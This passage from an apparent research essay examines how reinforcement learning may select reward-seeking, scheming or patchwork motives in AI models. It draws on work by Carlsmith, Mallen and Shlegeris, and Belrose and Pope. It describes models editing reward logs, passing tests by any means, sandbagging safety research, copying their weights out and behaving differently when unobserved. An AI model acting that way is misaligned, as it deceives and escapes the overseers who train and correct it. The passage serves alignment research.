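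The next step is to find the motive's target on the graph and ask whether pursuing that target would also lead training to select the motive. Take an agent that wants a high reward number in the log files. If its best option is to pass the tests, doing so raises both the logged number and the real reward, so training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the log files directly, it can raise the logged number without changing the real reward, and training does not strengthen the motive. How well the motive is adapted to training therefore depends on what the agent is able to do.

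### Motives that tie

Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motive that could all lead to the highest possible reward in this example.

Fitness-seekers pursue their own selection or something that closely causes it. Reward-seekers are the best-known kind. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that reward itself isn't a privileged target, and describes several closely related kinds. One of them pursues the return on its current action, which is the sum of later rewards with distant ones discounted. If training gives a single reward at the end of each task, this model and an ordinary reward-seeker behave identically. If rewards arrive at several points, the two can differ. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a model that pursues return prefers 1 point now to 1.05 points at the next step, which it values at 0.945. A model that wants the largest total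 would wait.

Schemers pursue a consequence of being selected. For example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run needs power in deployment, so it has to get through training first. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, provided the model understands its situation well enough.

The last kind is a "kludge", a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the right behaviour. The coding agent might want to pass tests when there are tests and to please the rater when there is a rater. Mallen and Shlegeris see a reason to doubt that kludges survive varied training. A kludge has no suitable motive for a new type of task, while a fitness-seeker that can work out what earns reward already has a reason to do it. Training on the new task then strengthens the general motive. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, and one narrow motive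 for each could then be enough.

The ties are less exact than they appear in the graph. A schemer might reduce its chance of being selected by underperforming on safety research, trying to copy its weights elsewhere, or getting caught after mistaking a trap for a real opportunity. Developers also choose models using criteria other than training reward. In an "honest test", researchers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it expects the researchers to retrain it afterwards. A model that wants influence in deployment should refuse, and so should a careful schemer. Such tests can therefore break ties between motives that earn equal training reward, although Redwood Research warns that removing every reward-seeker they reveal may leave models that are harder to detect.

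### What the implicit priors are supposed to do

A model with the motives developers want often earns less than the maximum reward. If some tests are wrong, an honest agent that writes correct code earns less than one that passes every test by any means. Mallen and Shlegeris don't rule out the honest agent, because real training doesn't push a model all the way to the maximum. They compare their approach to Bayesian inference, in which the prior still affects the conclusion after the evidence arrives.

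We can roughly illustrate the trade-off by applying the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to motives instead of answers. Suppose the intended motive starts 100 times as likely as reward-seeking but earns 0.1 less reward. With β = 0.05, the difference in reward multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the intended motive is still 13.5 times as likely. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, and reward-seeking becomes 220 times as likely as the intended motive. Two motives with equal reward keep their starting odds, as the two right answers did.

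Mallen and Shlegeris discuss these sources of advantage:

| Source | What it might favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Motives close to those of the pretrained model | Training may never try the alternatives |
| Simplicity | Fitness-seekers and schemers over patchworks | One goal covers every situation |
| Counting | Schemers over fitness-seekers | Many different long-term goals lead to scheming |
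| Speed | Patchworks over fitness-seekers, and fitness-seekers over schemers | Less reasoning before each action |
| Loss of unused reasoning | Fitness-seekers over schemers | Training never calls on the reasons to stop seeking reward |
| Salience | Intended motives | Developers describe them to the model |

These sources differ in how long they last. Mallen and Shlegeris expect more reinforcement learning to weaken the influence of pretraining, but not the tendency to lose unused reasoning. A schemer's network needs something equivalent to "seek reward only while this serves my real goal". If that condition never changes what the model does in training, reward does not preserve it, and a penalty on large weights would gradually erase it, as it did the traces of the starting weights in the four-weight network. This argument is weaker for a schemer that regularly checks whether it is time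 to act, because checking uses the relevant weights.

### Speed on both sides of the split

As the commenter noticed, it is ambiguous whether speed is a prior or only another way of earning reward. Suppose developers subtract 0.001 from the reward for every token, and a schemer writes 50 more tokens than a reward-seeker because it first considers whether to cooperate. The schemer then earns 0.05 less, so the two models no longer tie, and with β = 0.01 the formula would reduce the schemer's odds by a factor of about 150. In this case speed already affects reward, so it would be a mistake to count it again among the priors.

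The limit on a network's depth, by contrast, restricts which models are available to be rewarded at all. If a schemer's reasoning needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, no setting of the weights can perform it in a single pass. The model could still spread its reasoning over several tokens, and any length penalty would then apply. If gradient descent favored short computations, that would be an extra criterion, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence that it does.

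Speed and simplicity can also overlap. Carlsmith points out that extra reasoning takes weights to implement, so a schemer's extra reasoning may require a more complicated network instead of a longer computation. Anyone who adds up the advantages of each kind of model has to decide whether to count this reasoning under speed or under simplicity, and count it only once.

### The counting argument

The best-known argument for expecting schemers is the counting argument, which depends entirely on the criteria other than reward. Carlsmith illustrates it with a model that training rewards for collecting gold coins within an episode, a stretch of training that shares one reward. A training saint has to want gold coins in that episode, and a reward-seeker has to want reward. But a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and any of these goals would give it a reason to collect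 the coins for now. More of the possible models with high reward are therefore schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He doesn't fully accept it, because it treats every model as equally likely when kinds of model may differ in ways that affect training. To show how quickly training could overcome a difference in numbers, he imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like, or about 10³⁰ to 1. If one step of gradient descent can halve the options, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio. A large training run may have more than a million steps.

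This reply works only if each step removes a larger share of schemers than of other models. If each step halves both groups, the ratio of schemers to other models stays at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 however many steps there are. If each step keeps 50% of the schemers and 51% of the others, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.02 each time and takes about 3,500 steps to reach 1 to 1, which would still be a small part of a large run. But reward can't distinguish between models that behave identically in training, so even this small advantage has to come from a small difference in reward or from an extra criterion. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires might supply one.

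Carlsmith compares the remaining problem to guessing where someone called Bob went for dinner. In one version, Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Treating every restaurant as equally likely gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food, while treating every cuisine as equally likely gives 33%. Both figures are poor guides if Bob loves Mexican food. Carlsmith ends up with what he calls a hazy counting argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. This argument relies partly on the number of goals that could lead to scheming. A model might also game its training because it wants the company's staff to get pay rises, but hardly anyone worries about that because so few goals lead to it.

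### The case against counting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They begin with a parallel argument whose conclusion we know to be false. A network that has learned to add four-digit numbers must give the right answers on new problems, while one that has only memorised its training problems can give any answers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. If we picked a function at random from all those that fit the 992 training problems in their example, we would expect about 0.005% accuracy on the rest, but real networks generalise far better.

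Ordinary training tends to find solutions that work on new data, even though bad solutions exist. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment with poisoned networks like the one Chiang and colleagues produced. These networks scored below 53% on new data where guessing would give 50%, while ordinary training from the same region of weights reached 98.5%. Counting the available functions would not predict this difference.

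Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how we list the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and we draw a random straight line across the circle from edge to edge. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole circle. A "random" line therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how to draw it, and the same is true of a random goal.

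Evan Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that their parallel argument wrongly counts functions, when gradient descent searches through weights and many settings of the weights can compute the same simple function. Take programs that are 100 bits long. If a general rule for addition takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs implement the rule. If storing the training answers takes 60 bits, the remaining 40 can produce up to 2⁴⁰ different patterns of behaviour on new problems, but only 2⁴⁰ programs store the answers this way. Programs that implement the general rule therefore outnumber them by a factor of about a trillion. This way of counting predicts that networks will generalise, which agrees with the evidence that random weights tend to compute simple functions.

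The corrected count doesn't settle whether schemers outnumber training saints. Suppose a network stores its goal in 50 bits, and one setting makes it a training saint while all the others make it a schemer. Counting only goals, schemers outnumber saints by about 2⁵⁰ to 1. Now suppose that scheming also needs 60 bits of additional machinery, which a saint could set in any way. Saints then outnumber schemers by about 1,000 to 1. If the machinery takes only 30 bits, schemers outnumber saints by about a million to 1. The 30-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of a billion, and nobody knows how to estimate how many bits the machinery needs.

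One commenter argued that the machinery might require very little extra, because a powerful model would already need to plan ahead and understand its situation to do its job. That is a fair point about some of what the machinery requires. Carlsmith considered the same trade-off in his answer to Belrose and Pope, and thought the extra reasoning mattered more than the advantage of a simpler goal.

### Whether models have goals to count

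The calculation also assumes that a network stores its goal in one place, where another goal could replace it without disturbing the rest of the network. Belrose and Pope doubt this, because a system that can serve any goal equally well has to carry information that is useless for the goal it has, and because training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling one from interchangeable parts. They think behaviour comes first and a goal only summarises it, so counting goals makes as little sense as counting functions.

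They add that even an explicit internal objective might have little control over what a system does. Suppose a hospital planner samples several surgical plans from a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, the planner would be more likely to pick an odd one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, but it wouldn't start plotting to avoid lawsuits. The objective only adjusts the language model's existing preferences among plans, much as reward adjusts a starting policy.

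This warning is useful for one kind of system, but it is too narrow to support the argument. A planner that chooses from a language model's ordinary suggestions can't do much with its objective, but a system that invents its own plans and understands their consequences might do more. Carlsmith replied that people do act on explicit goals, such as buying a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and that models as strategic as people would have goals in a fairly full sense. Belrose later agreed that some AI systems might be well described as having goals. The criticism of goals was a fallback for readers who still wanted to apply the principle of indifference.

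Belrose and Pope also think the fact that networks generalise discredits counting in general. Carlsmith replied by extending the story about Bob, whose town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Bob played golf last week. We would have been wrong to guess the cinema, but we learn nothing from this about where he likes to eat. Generalisation counts against schemers only if it reveals a preference that schemers fail to satisfy. If the preference is for simplicity, we still need to know whether schemers are simple.

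Belrose and Pope are right that a raw count can't give a probability, and Carlsmith had already declined to treat it as one. But their argument doesn't establish that a count provides no evidence at all, nor does it support their estimate of 0.1% or less for unintended scheming. *Counting arguments in AI safety* accepts that a count gives some evidence, though less the further it is from how training works. Its author adds a biological example in the comments. Most DNA sequences that could produce something as clever as a mouse would presumably produce no legs. Clever animals with legs are common anyway because evolution selected for legs, so a prediction based only on counting sequences would have been badly wrong.

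### Whether implicit priors explain too much

"Implicit priors" is explicitly a catch-all, so the term can cover any of the outcomes in the table above. If training produced a schemer, we could attribute that to counting. If it produced a reward-seeker or a patchwork, we could attribute that to speed. Without weights for the different sources, the model fits every outcome, which is the same problem as a regularisation function that may depend on the data in any way.

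Mallen and Shlegeris also define motives so broadly that any behaviour counts as a collection of them, since a model can always have a motive to do exactly what it does in a given situation. They consider this an advantage because it lets one framework cover both goals and habits. But it also means that "patchwork" can describe any model with full reward, including one that memorised the right action for every situation. The category is informative only if someone specifies which narrow motives to expect.

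A commenter made the related objection that methods that shape motives through text don't fit well as either selection by reward or a prior, partly because developers can apply them halfway through reinforcement learning. For example, Anthropic trains models on data they generate about their own character, and OpenAI teaches models a written specification. The reply was that selection in this framework isn't limited to reward and can include a complicated process, such as a model generating its own training data. This lets the framework cover these methods, but it also makes selection harder to define.

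The best defence is that the individual priors are easier to test than the category as a whole. Mallen has outlined a project to study simplicity, speed and salience separately. If an experiment found that doubling the penalty on reasoning reliably shifted models from one motive to another, with reward held equal, researchers could measure the strength of the speed prior, and the model would rule out some outcomes. Until then, the model works best as a checklist that can keep someone from assuming that high reward implies a reward-seeker. It can't be used to estimate how likely the alternatives are.

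### From low-level biases to motives

Research on inductive bias mostly concerns the functions a network computes, such as how smooth or simple they are, but schemers and reward-seekers differ in why they act. In one discussion of how to steer generalisation, a reader doubted that this research helps much in understanding such high-level properties, and the researcher who started the discussion agreed.

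Belrose and Pope note that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it sees subtle signs that it could get away with something. But an obedient model must also respond very differently to "delete the file" and "don't delete the file". To apply the bias, we would need to measure how small a change is in the network's internal representation of a situation, and a schemer might represent "I am being watched" and "I am alone" very differently. Belrose and Pope also point out that deep networks often act like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. This argument is stronger for reasoning inside a single forward pass than for a model that can write its reasoning out.

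The word "simple" causes a similar problem. Some arguments about schemers concern the simplicity of the goal and others the simplicity of the whole network, and the model with the simpler goal can have the more complex network, as in the 50-bit example. *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, another part of Carlsmith's report, warns against a "trivial" sense in which simpler hypotheses are more likely by definition. Belrose and Pope make much the same complaint. If "simple" means "likely under training", then it is circular to argue that training is likely to produce schemers because they are simple.

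Low-level biases are still relevant despite these objections, because motives have to exist in the weights somehow, and whatever determines which weights training reaches will affect motives too. But nobody can yet take two networks with different motives and equal reward and calculate which one a known bias makes training more likely to produce.

### Comparing models when the path matters

Mallen and Shlegeris's approach would fail under path dependence, which they illustrate with an AI that gets caught at a particular kind of cheating early in training and learns to avoid it. Later it could earn more by cheating more subtly, but it never tries. A graph of one typical episode leaves this out, because the effect of each episode depends on all the earlier ones. In a later clarification, they add that their model also omits reflection, by which an AI might revise its own aims, and that reflection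 could matter most.

Carlsmith describes conditions under which the path training takes might not matter. If training selects for speed strongly enough, it could first produce a schemer and then turn it into a reward-seeker, which does less reasoning. If it selects for simple goals strongly enough, it could turn a reward-seeker into a schemer. Comparing the finished models would then correctly predict which one training ends with, whichever came first. But this requires a route between the two along which each small change helps, and the earlier results on networks that keep traces of their starting weights show that such a route may not exist.

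He also considers a version of the counting argument that takes into account the path of training. Suppose a model has an imperfect goal, such as collecting round gold objects when only gold coins earn reward, and comes to understand that it is in training. Gradient descent will then tend to move it to the nearest goal that earns the maximum reward. Because so many goals lead to scheming, one of them is probably close by. Dropping the time limit from "gold coins in this episode", for instance, might be enough. But the intended goal is probably close too, since earlier training has been pushing the model towards it. Dropping the time limit may also require a single jump. If a slightly longer time horizon earns no more reward than a short one, nothing pushes the model towards an unlimited one.

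Whether scheming is common among possible goals is therefore a different question from whether it is easy to reach from a particular goal. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes a similar point about strategies. In its toy model, the solution that reinforcement learning finds can depend on which strategies happen to come up first, and the reward doesn't fully determine the trained model's reasoning.

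### A toy model of how reward-seeking emerges

*Physics of RL* (2026) tries to say when training would turn a model into a reward-seeker, and it adds a factor that a comparison of finished models leaves out, which is how fast each way of working improves. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Let p be the share that involve such reasoning, q their average reward, and ℓ the average reward of the rest, which rely on skills specific to the task. Then

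expected reward = p × q + (1 − p) × ℓ.

If training follows the gradient and all three quantities are equally easy to change, their log odds rise at these rates:

- p rises at p × (1 − p) × (q − ℓ)
- q rises at p × q × (1 − q)
- ℓ rises at (1 − p) × ℓ × (1 − ℓ)

Suppose reasoning about reward helps at first, with q = 0.6 and ℓ = 0.4, but the model does it only 1% of the time. Then p and q rise at about 0.002 each, while ℓ rises at 0.24, roughly a hundred times faster, because the task-specific skills get nearly all the practice. By the time they catch up, p has hardly risen, and further training lowers it, even though reward-seeking earned more reward at the start.

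The result can reverse when the model trains on many kinds of task. Suppose that what it learns about reasoning from reward carries over fully to every other task, and that task-specific skills don't carry over at all. With n tasks, the rates for p and q become n times as large, while the rate for ℓ stays the same. In a rough calculation from the same starting point, reward-seeking still loses with 50 tasks but wins with 100. *Physics of RL* therefore suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Mallen and Shlegeris's argument against patchworks supports the same conclusion.

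The model also yields a scaling law. While p is small, the outcome depends on the product n × p, since both reward-seeking rates depend on it. If the model being trained reasons about reward a tenth as often at the start, reward-seeking needs about ten times as many tasks to win. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line, and simulations with uneven tasks gave a similar pattern.

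Both ways of working can eventually approach full reward, so this is the kind of tie that defenders of the split have in mind. The outcome depends on how often the model reasoned about reward before reinforcement learning began, how useful that was early on, how quickly each skill improves and how well it transfers, rather than on the simplicity or number of the finished models. There are only a few of these factors, and a developer could in principle estimate them in advance, so the outcome is predictable even though it depends on the course of training, as with Brown and Young's maze agents.

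The toy model makes strong assumptions, treating reasoning about reward as all or nothing and letting the two kinds of skill improve separately. In practice, a reward-seeker could probably use most of the task-specific skills as well, which would make reward-seeking easier to reach. Reasoning about reward might also take time, which would make reward-seeking harder to reach. As a next step, *Physics of RL* proposes building small language models in which researchers can measure the starting share, the skills and the transfer, and then checking whether training follows the equations.

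Predictions about real models are also hard to test, because someone first has to identify the models' motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes trying to find out whether a model sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Honest tests are the usual method, but almost any question that touched on reward led the model to reason at length about what the testers really wanted and what they wanted it to believe. This reasoning was compatible with nearly any interpretation.
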